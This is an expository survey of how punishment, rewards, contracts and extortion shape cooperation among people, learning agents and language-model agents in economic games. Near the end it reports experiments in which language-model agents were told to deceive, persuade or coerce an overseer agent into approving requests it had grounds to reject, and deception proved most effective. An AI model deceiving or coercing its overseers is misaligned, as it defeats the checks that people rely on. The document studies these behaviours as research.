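The philosopher Francesco Guala has questioned whether costly punishment matters much outside the laboratory. Experimenters give players a cheap and safe way to punish, which everyday life seldom offers. Fehr and Gächter point to real cases of people punishing free riders. During the fuel shortage of 1979, American drivers fought with people who jumped the queue at petrol stations, and one driver was shot. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted shops and expelled strike-breakers from football teams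 and choirs.

These examples show that people punish, but shunning someone often takes little effort, and several people can share it. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may mostly punish by withholding help, which is less aggressive than a penalty and may do less damage to a relationship. It also saves the punisher money. In Sefton and colleagues' experiment, a player kept 10 cents by refusing to reward a free rider and lost 10 cents by imposing a penalty. Withholding help therefore creates no second-order dilemma, but it works only between people who would otherwise help each other. Rand and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested whether people punish mainly in this way.

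## Do language-model agents cooperate when they can reward and sanction each other?

Researchers now run the economists' games with language models instead of people. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. The experimenter writes a prompt with the rules of the game, the history so far and a request for a decision, and the game software turns the model's answer into a move.

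These agents' parameters stay fixed while they play, so a penalty can affect an agent only through the record of it in later prompts. The experiments therefore measure how a model behaves when it reads a given set of rules, not what the same rewards and penalties would teach a reinforcement learner over thousands of episodes.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven language-model agents played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of the two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's fund. The fund grew by 60% and the group's members shared it equally. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens to keep or to spend on each other. Each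 token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away from them.

Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. Agents saw what the others had done, but the others' labels changed every round, and agents could not talk to each other. The prompts gave them no goal.

| | Average contribution, of 20 | Rounds in the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
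|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93%, in the final rounds | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

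The reasoning models in the last three rows, which generate many intermediate steps before they answer, contributed less than the other models. The o1-mini agents mostly joined the group without sanctions, and their contributions fell towards zero. The o3-mini agents kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened.

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Having few free riders to punish cannot fully explain the difference, because people also contributed nearly everything and still punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence and suggest that the models may prefer friendly interactions.

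Preferring rewards to punishment protected earnings. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so without punishment, average earnings would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. This gives 48.2 for GPT-4o, almost exactly what its agents earned. It gives 51.2 for Llama, but its agents earned 46.8, so they must have spent about one token each per round on punishment. The Llama agents earned less than the GPT-4o agents despite contributing five more tokens on average.

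### Does reasoning weaken the will to punish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly by comparing models from four developers with and without it, in single-round games with 100 trials each. In second-party punishment, an agent can pay to penalize someone who failed to cooperate with it, while in third-party punishment the victim is another agent. The table gives the number of trials in which each model cooperated or punished.

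| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |

The fourth pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, cooperated at similar rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma (96 with thinking, 100 without). With thinking, it punished less on its own behalf but more on behalf of others, as DeepSeek did. Reasoning therefore reduced cooperation in all four families, but its effect on punishment depended on the model and the victim. A model can also punish defectors without cooperating itself. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 trials but penalized other defectors nearly every time.

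Prompting alone produced a similar drop in cooperation. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials of a public goods game when it answered immediately, and in 33% when it first reasoned through 15 steps.

Li and Shirado then ran groups of four agents, with different mixes of GPT-4o and o1, for ten rounds without sanctions. Groups of only GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents by free riding on them. Someone choosing a model for a single agent would therefore earn more by picking o1, but every group earns less as more people make that choice.

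### Punishment without the human effect

The option to punish usually raises contributions in experiments with people, but two 2026 studies found that it did not raise them among smaller open-weight models.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve such models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, in August 2026. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of the usual public goods game, with 20 tokens each. In one condition they could also pay 1 token to take 3 from another agent. This option significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The largest drop was 53% of the endowment.

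In a typical model, at least one agent spent points on punishment in 97% of runs, and spending was about 2.5 points per agent per round. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished, and their contributions did not change. This is consistent with punishment lowering contributions, but agents may instead have punished more when contributions fell.

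The reversal comes partly from how much the models give without punishment. People start by giving about half their tokens and then give less, so punishment has a decline to prevent. Of the eleven models with complete data, seven gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave the same, and one gave less. Five of them gave at least 89% of their tokens in the last round without punishment. In those groups there was almost no free riding to deter, so punishment could hardly raise contributions, though it could still lower them.

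That explanation does not apply to the other study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), in which six sizes of Qwen 2.5 played the game of Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. Without punishment, agents gave between 8 and 16 of 20 tokens in the last round, so they had room to give more. Punishment lowered contributions slightly at every size, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens in the human studies Teo used for comparison.

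| Size, in billions of parameters | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, with punishment | Change in punishment received for each extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The last column shows whom the agents punished. A positive number means that generous agents received more punishment than stingy ones, the antisocial pattern that Herrmann and colleagues found in some societies. Revenge explains part of this pattern in people, but here the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next. Agents at two model sizes, 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, punished the highest contributors in round one, before anyone had been punished. Teo warns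 that which group the agents punished more was unstable and changed with the wording of the prompt.

The largest model did punish low contributors, but its contributions still did not rise. Punishing the right players is evidently not enough if they do not respond. Teo's other tests point to the same weakness. When told in the prompt what the other three players would give, the largest model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each token of theirs, close to the human range. The models did not adjust this way over the ten rounds of an actual game, where their contributions stayed flat or rose, while those of the human comparison group fell by almost a token per round.

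Teo also replaced the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points" to test whether the word itself deterred the models. No label was consistently best, and Teo concludes that the cost of sanctions, not their name, lowers contributions. The test rules out a simple reaction to a harsh word, but it did not vary the cost. The label also mattered a good deal within the 14-billion-parameter model, where the last-round contribution was 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points". The software also counted any unreadable answer as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

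### Managers who reward and punish

Groups can also give one member the power to reward and penalize the others. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a public goods game with five agents and 20 rounds. One of the players served as manager and saw what each agent had contributed, while the others saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on rewards and up to 10 on penalties. Each token raised or lowered the target's payoff by 3. Depending on the condition, the same agent stayed manager throughout, the role rotated, or the group held an election every five rounds. The agents were prompted to maximize their own earnings.

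Without a manager or any communication, the models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed something in nearly every round, Grok 3 did so in 16% of cases, and Qwen Plus never did. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so these rates overstate how much some models cooperated. Claude, for example, scored 100% by giving 10 of its 20 tokens.

With a manager, Grok's rate rose to 100% and Qwen's to between 56% and 76%. Seyedin and colleagues credit enforcement for this, but in this comparison only the groups with managers could exchange messages. In a separate experiment with messages and no manager, Grok reached 95% and Qwen 62%. Messaging therefore accounts for most of the improvement in groups that ran a single model.

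Groups of mixed models give a cleaner test because their agents could talk whether or not they had an elected manager. With a manager, all six mixtures cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, the mixture that excluded Qwen did equally well, but cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five that included it. When Qwen and Grok were in the same group, both drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. But four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing 99.5% of the time without a manager. Sanctions seem to matter once a group has too many defectors for its other members to bring into line by example.

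A model could manage a group well without being a good contributor. Groups that Grok managed earned nearly as much as those managed by Claude, the best manager overall, although Grok rarely contributed on its own. GPT-4o contributed reliably but seldom used its powers, and was a mediocre manager.

Elections rarely replaced the manager. Groups made up of a single model kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in 4 of 48 elections. Challengers split the vote, so the incumbent won with the largest share. When the job paid a salary of 5 tokens per round, five of the six models privately offered favours for votes, compared with two when it was unpaid. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to their end.

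### Punishment and voted norms in a shared fishery

The experiments described so far told agents the payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) withheld them in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents fished from a shared stock that regrew between rounds, and had to use their own results and reports about others to work out how much fishing was too much. An agent could pay to punish another for overfishing. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a rule in plain language and the group voted on which to adopt. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

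When fish grew quickly, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while groups running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, never contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game. In the fishing game, it kept revising its group's fishing target, while GPT-4o left its target almost unchanged. When fish grew slowly, groups running smaller models collapsed early whether their prompts described them as selfish or altruistic.

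Voting on a rule helped groups last longer. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from successful members lasted 16 rounds on average, while groups that voted but could not copy one another lasted 27. The effect of punishment is harder to judge because Gupta and colleagues removed it only in simulations with simple rule-based agents, not with language models. In those simulations, the stock ran out faster without punishment.

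### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile, testing each on the same models and games. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played every possible match-up in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The prompts told each agent to maximize its own points.

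In a single round with nothing added to the game, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points in about 80% of cases. The gap in cooperation that earlier studies found between reasoning models and others had largely closed by the end of 2025, because the others had stopped cooperating too. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced.

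They then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see what the new partner did before. In a fuller version they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players may hand their decision to a third party that has announced its plan in advance, for example to cooperate if everyone delegates and to defect otherwise.
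- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

Each agent proposed its own contract, which stated who would pay whom, and how much, for each combination of actions. Every agent then marked all the proposals it approved of, and the one with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Each agent decided whether to accept the winner, and then they played the game with the payments built into the payoffs, so an agent that accepted a contract could not refuse to pay. Their Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual one with 3 added to every payoff, so a contract that makes a lone defector pay its victim 1.5 would make cooperation dominant here too.

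Tewolde and colleagues report earnings on a scale where 0 is what agents get if they all defect and 1 is what they get if they all cooperate. They also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned more.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch to the models that earn more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the fuller history | 0.23 | – |
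| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best in the mixed population. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that agents proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, and 81% did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder, with Claude succeeding 83% of the time and the other models 50% to 67%. One good proposal is enough for a group, and in most settings at least one won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. Once a contract was in force, choosing an action was simple. Mediation did less well at first because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

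In the switching calculation, competition without a mechanism drove out the more cooperative models and lowered everyone's earnings. With repetition, mediation or contracts, competition instead removed the models that made mistakes, and cooperation became nearly complete. Repetition needs neither a trusted third party nor anyone to enforce payments.

Reputation was a disappointing way to encourage cooperation. Agents were less willing to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Giving agents more information about the past reduced cooperation further. Tewolde and colleagues proved that every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and that the simpler form can support it in an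 ordinary equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, and the proof does not establish which equilibrium the models will reach.

The gains from contracts were also unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. An agent can exceed 1 only by receiving payments from others or defecting against agents that cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues' proof also allows for such inequality, since an agent that proposes a contract can keep most of the gain.

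CoopEval did not let agents punish each other or give each other rewards outside a contract, so it does not show how peer sanctions would compare with the mechanisms it tested. Contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. In a Stag Hunt, they were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to hunt together.

### Prompt wording and memorized experiments

A model's choices can depend on details that should not matter. In Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1, even though the payoffs were unchanged. Only 8 of 71 comparisons involving such details showed a significant shift. Changes to the content of the prompt, such as a selfish personality or an instruction to think step by step, shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. The step-by-step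 instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points.

In the sanctioning experiments, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents no goal in the prompt, while Seyedin and colleagues and the CoopEval team told them to maximize their own earnings. This difference alone can make a model look cooperative in one experiment and selfish in another. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that most studies measure cooperation with a single set of payoffs. A reported cooperation rate may therefore reflect the size of the payoffs or the framing more than any stable trait of the model.

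The text that models train on also includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, along with results from human players. To separate memory from calculation, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer the best choice. In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or gets nothing. Bin Tareaf gave 40 points to anyone who refused, so accepting less than 40 meant losing points. Of the twelve models, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the set, set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10. In a repeated dilemma with payoffs that always favoured cooperation, three of ten models still defected in the last round, as textbooks predict for the ordinary game.

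If a model is repeating what it has read, good behaviour in a standard game is weak evidence of what it would do with an unfamiliar contract or system of fines. But Teo's results suggest that models do not repeat everything they have read. The Qwen 2.5 agents did not reproduce the finding that punishment raises contributions, which is among the best known in the field.

### Few runs and fast-changing models

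Many of these results come from only a few runs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest setting, which they ran once because of the expense. CoopEval repeated each match-up three times, so its averages over many match-ups are more reliable than the result of any single match-up. Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition five times and did not report the spread, which can be large. Two of their experiments included groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents with no manager and no messages, and the agents contributed in 96% of cases in one experiment and 55.5% in the other.

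Developers also replace models faster than researchers can test them, and the replacements can behave very differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

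These rates are consistent with the near-universal defection in CoopEval because Affonso's cooperation games lasted several rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so it separates models that cooperate only to avoid retaliation from those that cooperate regardless. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026) reported a similar split. Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners to the end, GPT-5.2 reliably defected in the last round, and Gemini 3 did either, depending on the circumstances.

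The newest model named in the experiments with peer or managerial punishment is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Tests of later models have looked at other aspects of cooperation. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026) examined what GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 would give up for another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol would not let a counterparty be shut down in exchange for a modest payment unless that agent seemed similar enough to itself, for instance because it had similar goals. When the prompt described repeated evaluations, the model became much less willing to give up anything for its counterparty, although repetition normally makes helping worthwhile for a selfish agent.

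## Can an agent use rewards and penalties to exploit others?

An agent can use incentives to make a co-player cooperate while the agent itself defects. The LIO agent did this when Yang and colleagues paired it with a plain policy-gradient learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In that outcome, the environment gives the LIO agent 0 and the plain learner −3, the worst payoff in the game. The learner keeps cooperating because it trains on its total reward, including incentives. To sustain this, the LIO agent has to reward cooperation by at least 1 more than defection, and it could give at most 3 per round. The learner's total reward should therefore lie between −2 and 0, which is at least as good as mutual defection, but its reward from the environment alone is 1 lower than if both had defected. The LIO agent lost nothing by giving incentives in this game. Whether the learner benefits overall depends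 on whether the incentives are worth anything to it outside training.

### Payments and threats

Suppose incentives change the agents' actual rewards, so that a payment reduces the giver's reward and a fine destroys some of the target's. A defector can then get its co-player to cooperate by paying for cooperation or threatening to fine defection.

| What the defector does | Co-player's payoff if it cooperates | Co-player's payoff if it defects | Defector's payoff once the co-player has chosen the better option |
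|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Pays 1.1 for cooperation | −1.9 | −2 | −1.1 |
| Fines defection 1.1 | −3 | −3.1 | 0 |

The payment leaves the co-player slightly better off than mutual defection would, but the threat pushes the co-player down to −3, which is worse than it would get if the defector could not fine it.

A plain learner responds to the payment and the threat in the same way, because its update depends only on how much better cooperating is than defecting, and that difference is 0.1 in both cases. The payment raised the learner's payoff and the threat lowered it, but this doesn't affect the update.

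A defecting agent has a reason to threaten its co-player with penalties rather than offer rewards, since it can stop penalizing once the co-player cooperates but would have to keep rewarding it. Penalties are therefore as useful for exploiting a co-player as for maintaining cooperation.

The size of a fine does not show whether an agent is using it to promote cooperation or to exploit its co-player. A cooperator that fines defection 1.1 can bring the pair to mutual cooperation, at −1 each, but a defector that imposes the same fine for defection brings its co-player to −3. Comparing the target's payoff with what it would have received if nobody could give incentives is more informative.

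### Bribes that harm a third party

A reward can benefit both the agent that gives it and the agent that receives it while harming a third. Suppose an action by agent B lowers B's payoff by 1, raises agent A's by 3 and lowers agent C's by 5. B would not take this action without a reward, but if A transfers between 1 and 3 of its own payoff to B, both A and B end up better off.

| | A | B | C | Total |
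|---|---|---|---|---|
| B does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B acts, and A pays 2 | +1 | +1 | −5 | −3 |

The incentive only moves reward from A to B, so the total falls by 3 however large the incentive is. A LIO agent in A's position would learn to give this incentive if it lost little enough by doing so, because it trains its incentive function on its own extrinsic return, which does not include C's loss.

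C could stop the act if it knew about the offer and could make its own. A will pay at most 3, which leaves B at most 2 after the cost of acting, so C could avoid losing 5 by paying B slightly more than 2 to do nothing. But C would then be about 2 worse off than if A could not pay B, and B would be paid for not doing something it would not have done without A's offer. If the loss of 5 were split among fifty agents at 0.1 each, none of them would make this payment alone.

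### Extortion through ordinary moves

An agent can also extort without any payments or fines, by making its moves depend on what its co-player did. In the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved, a player can unilaterally force the relationship

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

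Here $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the extorter's and the co-player's average payoffs per round, and *P* is the payoff for mutual defection, which is −2 in the usual game. The extortion factor χ is at least 1. When χ = 3, the extorter's payoff exceeds *P* by three times as much as the co-player's does.

The extorter needs to remember only the last round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round, such as $p_{CD}$ for the case in which it cooperated and the co-player defected. Press and Dyson derive the result with determinants, but there is a shorter route. Over a long game, the extorter's rate of cooperation is the same whether one counts from the first round or the second. If $v_{CC}$, $v_{CD}$, $v_{DC}$ and $v_{DD}$ are the shares of rounds that end in each outcome, then

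$$(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC} + (p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD} + p_{DC}\,v_{DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{DD} = 0$$

The co-player can change the shares but cannot break this equation. The extorter now chooses its probabilities so that the number in front of each share equals

$$\varphi\,[(\text{own payoff} - P) - \chi\,(\text{co-player's payoff} - P)]$$

for that outcome, where φ is a positive number small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. The whole sum is then φ times $(s_X - P) - \chi(s_Y - P)$. Since the sum has to be zero, the relationship above holds whatever the co-player does.

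For the usual payoffs, a factor of 3 and φ = 1/14, the strategy is as follows.

| Last round | Extorter's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 86% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 50% |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 36% |
| Both defected | 0% |

The co-player does best by always cooperating. The extorter then cooperates in five rounds out of seven and averages −0.71, while the co-player averages −1.57. With a factor of 10, they would average −0.57 and −1.86. The extorter can never average more than −0.5 against a co-player that always cooperates, and as it approaches that limit, the co-player gains almost nothing by cooperating. A strategy with a factor of 1 is fair, and tit-for-tat is one example.

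Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory does not help the co-player. The co-player can refuse the extortion by always defecting, which brings both players to −2. Refusing lowers the co-player's payoff by 0.43 per round and the extorter's by 1.29, so it may persuade an extorter that still adapts its strategy to accept a smaller share. If the extorter's strategy is fixed, refusing only lowers both payoffs.

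People give in to extorters that cannot change their strategy. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs with fixed strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

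### Learners that discover extortion

M-FOS, a method from Lu and colleagues, trains an agent to maximize its reward over many of its co-player's updates. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that M-FOS learned extortion without being programmed to, which surprised the researchers. Against a co-player that always played the best response to M-FOS's next policy, M-FOS averaged a reward of −0.71, exactly what an extortion factor of 3 yields against full cooperation.

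M-FOS did even better against a naive learner, scoring −0.51 to the learner's −2.14. True extortion cannot push a co-player below −2, since the co-player could always defect. M-FOS did so because the naive learner improves its policy in small steps and never catches up with M-FOS's changes. The gap was smaller when Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm instead of PPO (−0.75 to −1.69), and it was also smaller in Zhou and colleagues' later comparison.

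The same happened in Coin, where neural networks controlled both agents. M-FOS scored 44.26 against an ordinary PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two ordinary PPO learners playing each other scored about 4 each.

### When two extorters meet

Two agents with fixed extortion strategies do badly together, because each one's gain over −2 would have to be several times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) concludes that in a population, extortion strategies evolve into less coercive ones unless extorters can recognize each other and treat each other differently.

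Learning agents can escape this outcome because an extorter makes cooperation profitable for its co-player, so two extorters that both learn push each other towards cooperating more. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with agents that could observe how their co-players learned. These agents learned to extort naive learners, but when two of them then trained against each other, they shifted from extortion to cooperation.

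Groups that included naive learners reached cooperation even if every agent started out defecting, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. With no naive learners to observe, the agents had no evidence that their behaviour could change anyone's future strategy. LOLA agents that looked ahead by simulating a few of their co-player's updates cooperated, but those that simulated many tried to extort each other, and both earned little.

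In February 2026, Weis and colleagues showed that the same process works without naive learners. They used the sequence models described earlier, which adapt to a co-player within a single episode. They first trained an agent against randomly generated fixed strategies until it could work out which strategy it faced and respond well within a 100-round game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. The first agent's ability to adapt made it exploitable, because an agent that adapts can be taught to cooperate on bad terms.

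With the usual payoffs, one of Weis and colleagues' two training methods produced an extorter that averaged about −1.1, slightly less than the −1 of mutual cooperation but more than its co-player got. The other method produced an extorter that averaged about −0.75. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then in its parameters. Extorters trained with the first method became cooperative, but some pairs trained with the second later fell back into defection.

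Under both methods, agents learned to cooperate when they spent half of their training episodes with each other and half with fixed strategies. Agents ended up in mutual defection when they trained only with each other, or when they received a label identifying their co-player and so no longer had to work out whom they were facing.

Agents that try to exploit each other can also both lose heavily. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Chicken in which a driver that goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither does. LOLA agents learned to go straight to force their co-players to swerve. This worked against naive learners, where LOLA averaged 0.94, but when two LOLA agents played each other, each averaged −85.96.

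### Ignoring and faking incentives

Agents can also cheat in the exchange of incentives itself. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this with simulated robots that learned with LIO in Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma. One robot in each group did not follow LIO.

In one test, that robot ignored all the incentives it received but kept sending its own, and it earned more than the others. In Escape Room, this also helped the group find the best total in 37.5% fewer episodes with two robots and 25% fewer with four. Some robot has to go through the door anyway, so having one that ignored rewards for pulling the lever may have settled the roles earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector has no useful role, the robot reached its own highest payoff but the pair missed the best total.

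In another test, the robot sent large rewards regardless of what the recipients did. These overwhelmed the real incentives, and the group mostly stopped completing the task. LIO agents add every incentive they receive to their reward without checking it, much as DRIVE agents accept whatever rewards their neighbours report.

When a robot refused to take part or worked against its own reward, the result depended on whether the group could do without it. A group of four that needed only two robots at the lever still reached the best total, but groups that needed every member failed completely.

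### Why count a peer's signal as reward?

The robot that ignored incentives raises the question of why any agent should count them. Agents in these experiments do so because their designers wrote incentives into their reward. A designer who cares about extrinsic reward has a reason to leave out incentives that are only numbers in a training program.

Suppose two designers each decide whether their LIO agent counts incentives in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents count them, both learn to cooperate. If neither does, both are ordinary learners and defect. If only one does, it learns to cooperate while the other defects, as in Yang and colleagues' mixed pair. The table gives the extrinsic rewards.

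| | Co-player counts incentives | Co-player ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts incentives** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Ignores incentives** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Choosing whether to count incentives has the same structure as the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with counting them in place of cooperating. So worthless signals can support cooperation only if something else makes every agent count them, such as a common designer or a rule that others can check.

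Incentives that consist of money, energy or computing time are different because an agent can use them. An agent that receives 1.1 for cooperating therefore has a selfish reason to respond. Penalties that take these resources away also affect agents that would prefer to ignore the penalties.

### Threats between language-model agents

Language-model agents receive threats only as text. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues tested whether one such agent could change another's decision by persuasion, deception or coercion, defining coercion as threatening and imposing penalties.

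In three of the five settings, an agent asked an overseer to approve something the overseer had grounds to reject under its guidelines. The table shows how many percentage points approval rose when the prompt told the agent to use each method.

| Method | Average rise in approval |
|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 |
| Persuasion | 18.9 |
| Coercion | 5.7 |

Part of each rise may come from the set-up. Overseers in these runs could change a rejection later, while runs without an influence prompt ended at the first decision. Coercion had less effect partly because some models refused to use it, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused in 95% of its runs.

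The experimenters also gave the coercing agent its leverage in advance, through tools that could harm the overseer or a person in the scenario. Smith and colleagues do not consider this setup especially realistic for high-stakes uses. The tests show what a model can do with power over another agent when told to use it, but not whether it would seek such power or threaten anyone unprompted.

Overseers mostly dismissed the threats. When they rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it did not affect their decision. No overseer cited a threat as its reason for approving. But nearly all threats came with arguments, so the arguments may have persuaded the overseers that approved, or those overseers may have given in to the threats and cited the arguments to avoid admitting it.

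Threats had more effect between equals. In another setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent told to negotiate fairly got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs, and an agent told to coerce got it in 53.5%. But 44.7% of coercive negotiations ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. That share may be too high, because these runs allowed fewer messages than the others. Press and Dyson's extorter faces the same risk, since its co-player can refuse, leaving both worse off.

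Deception secured the preferred slot more often, in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended without a deal. An agent that withstands open threats may therefore still be easy to exploit by other means. Similarly, in *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), an opponent optimized for profit steered language-model agents into poor choices with ordinary negotiating tactics, such as urgency and plausible constraints. Some agents accepted losses they could easily have avoided.

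### Refusing incentives

LIO agents cannot reject an incentive. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some, depending on how it judges the giver's behaviour. One simple rule would be to accept incentives only from agents that cooperate themselves. That rule would have protected the plain learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it would also block useful incentives in Escape Room and Cleanup. In those games, the group does best when one agent avoids the work that brings no direct benefit and rewards others for doing it.

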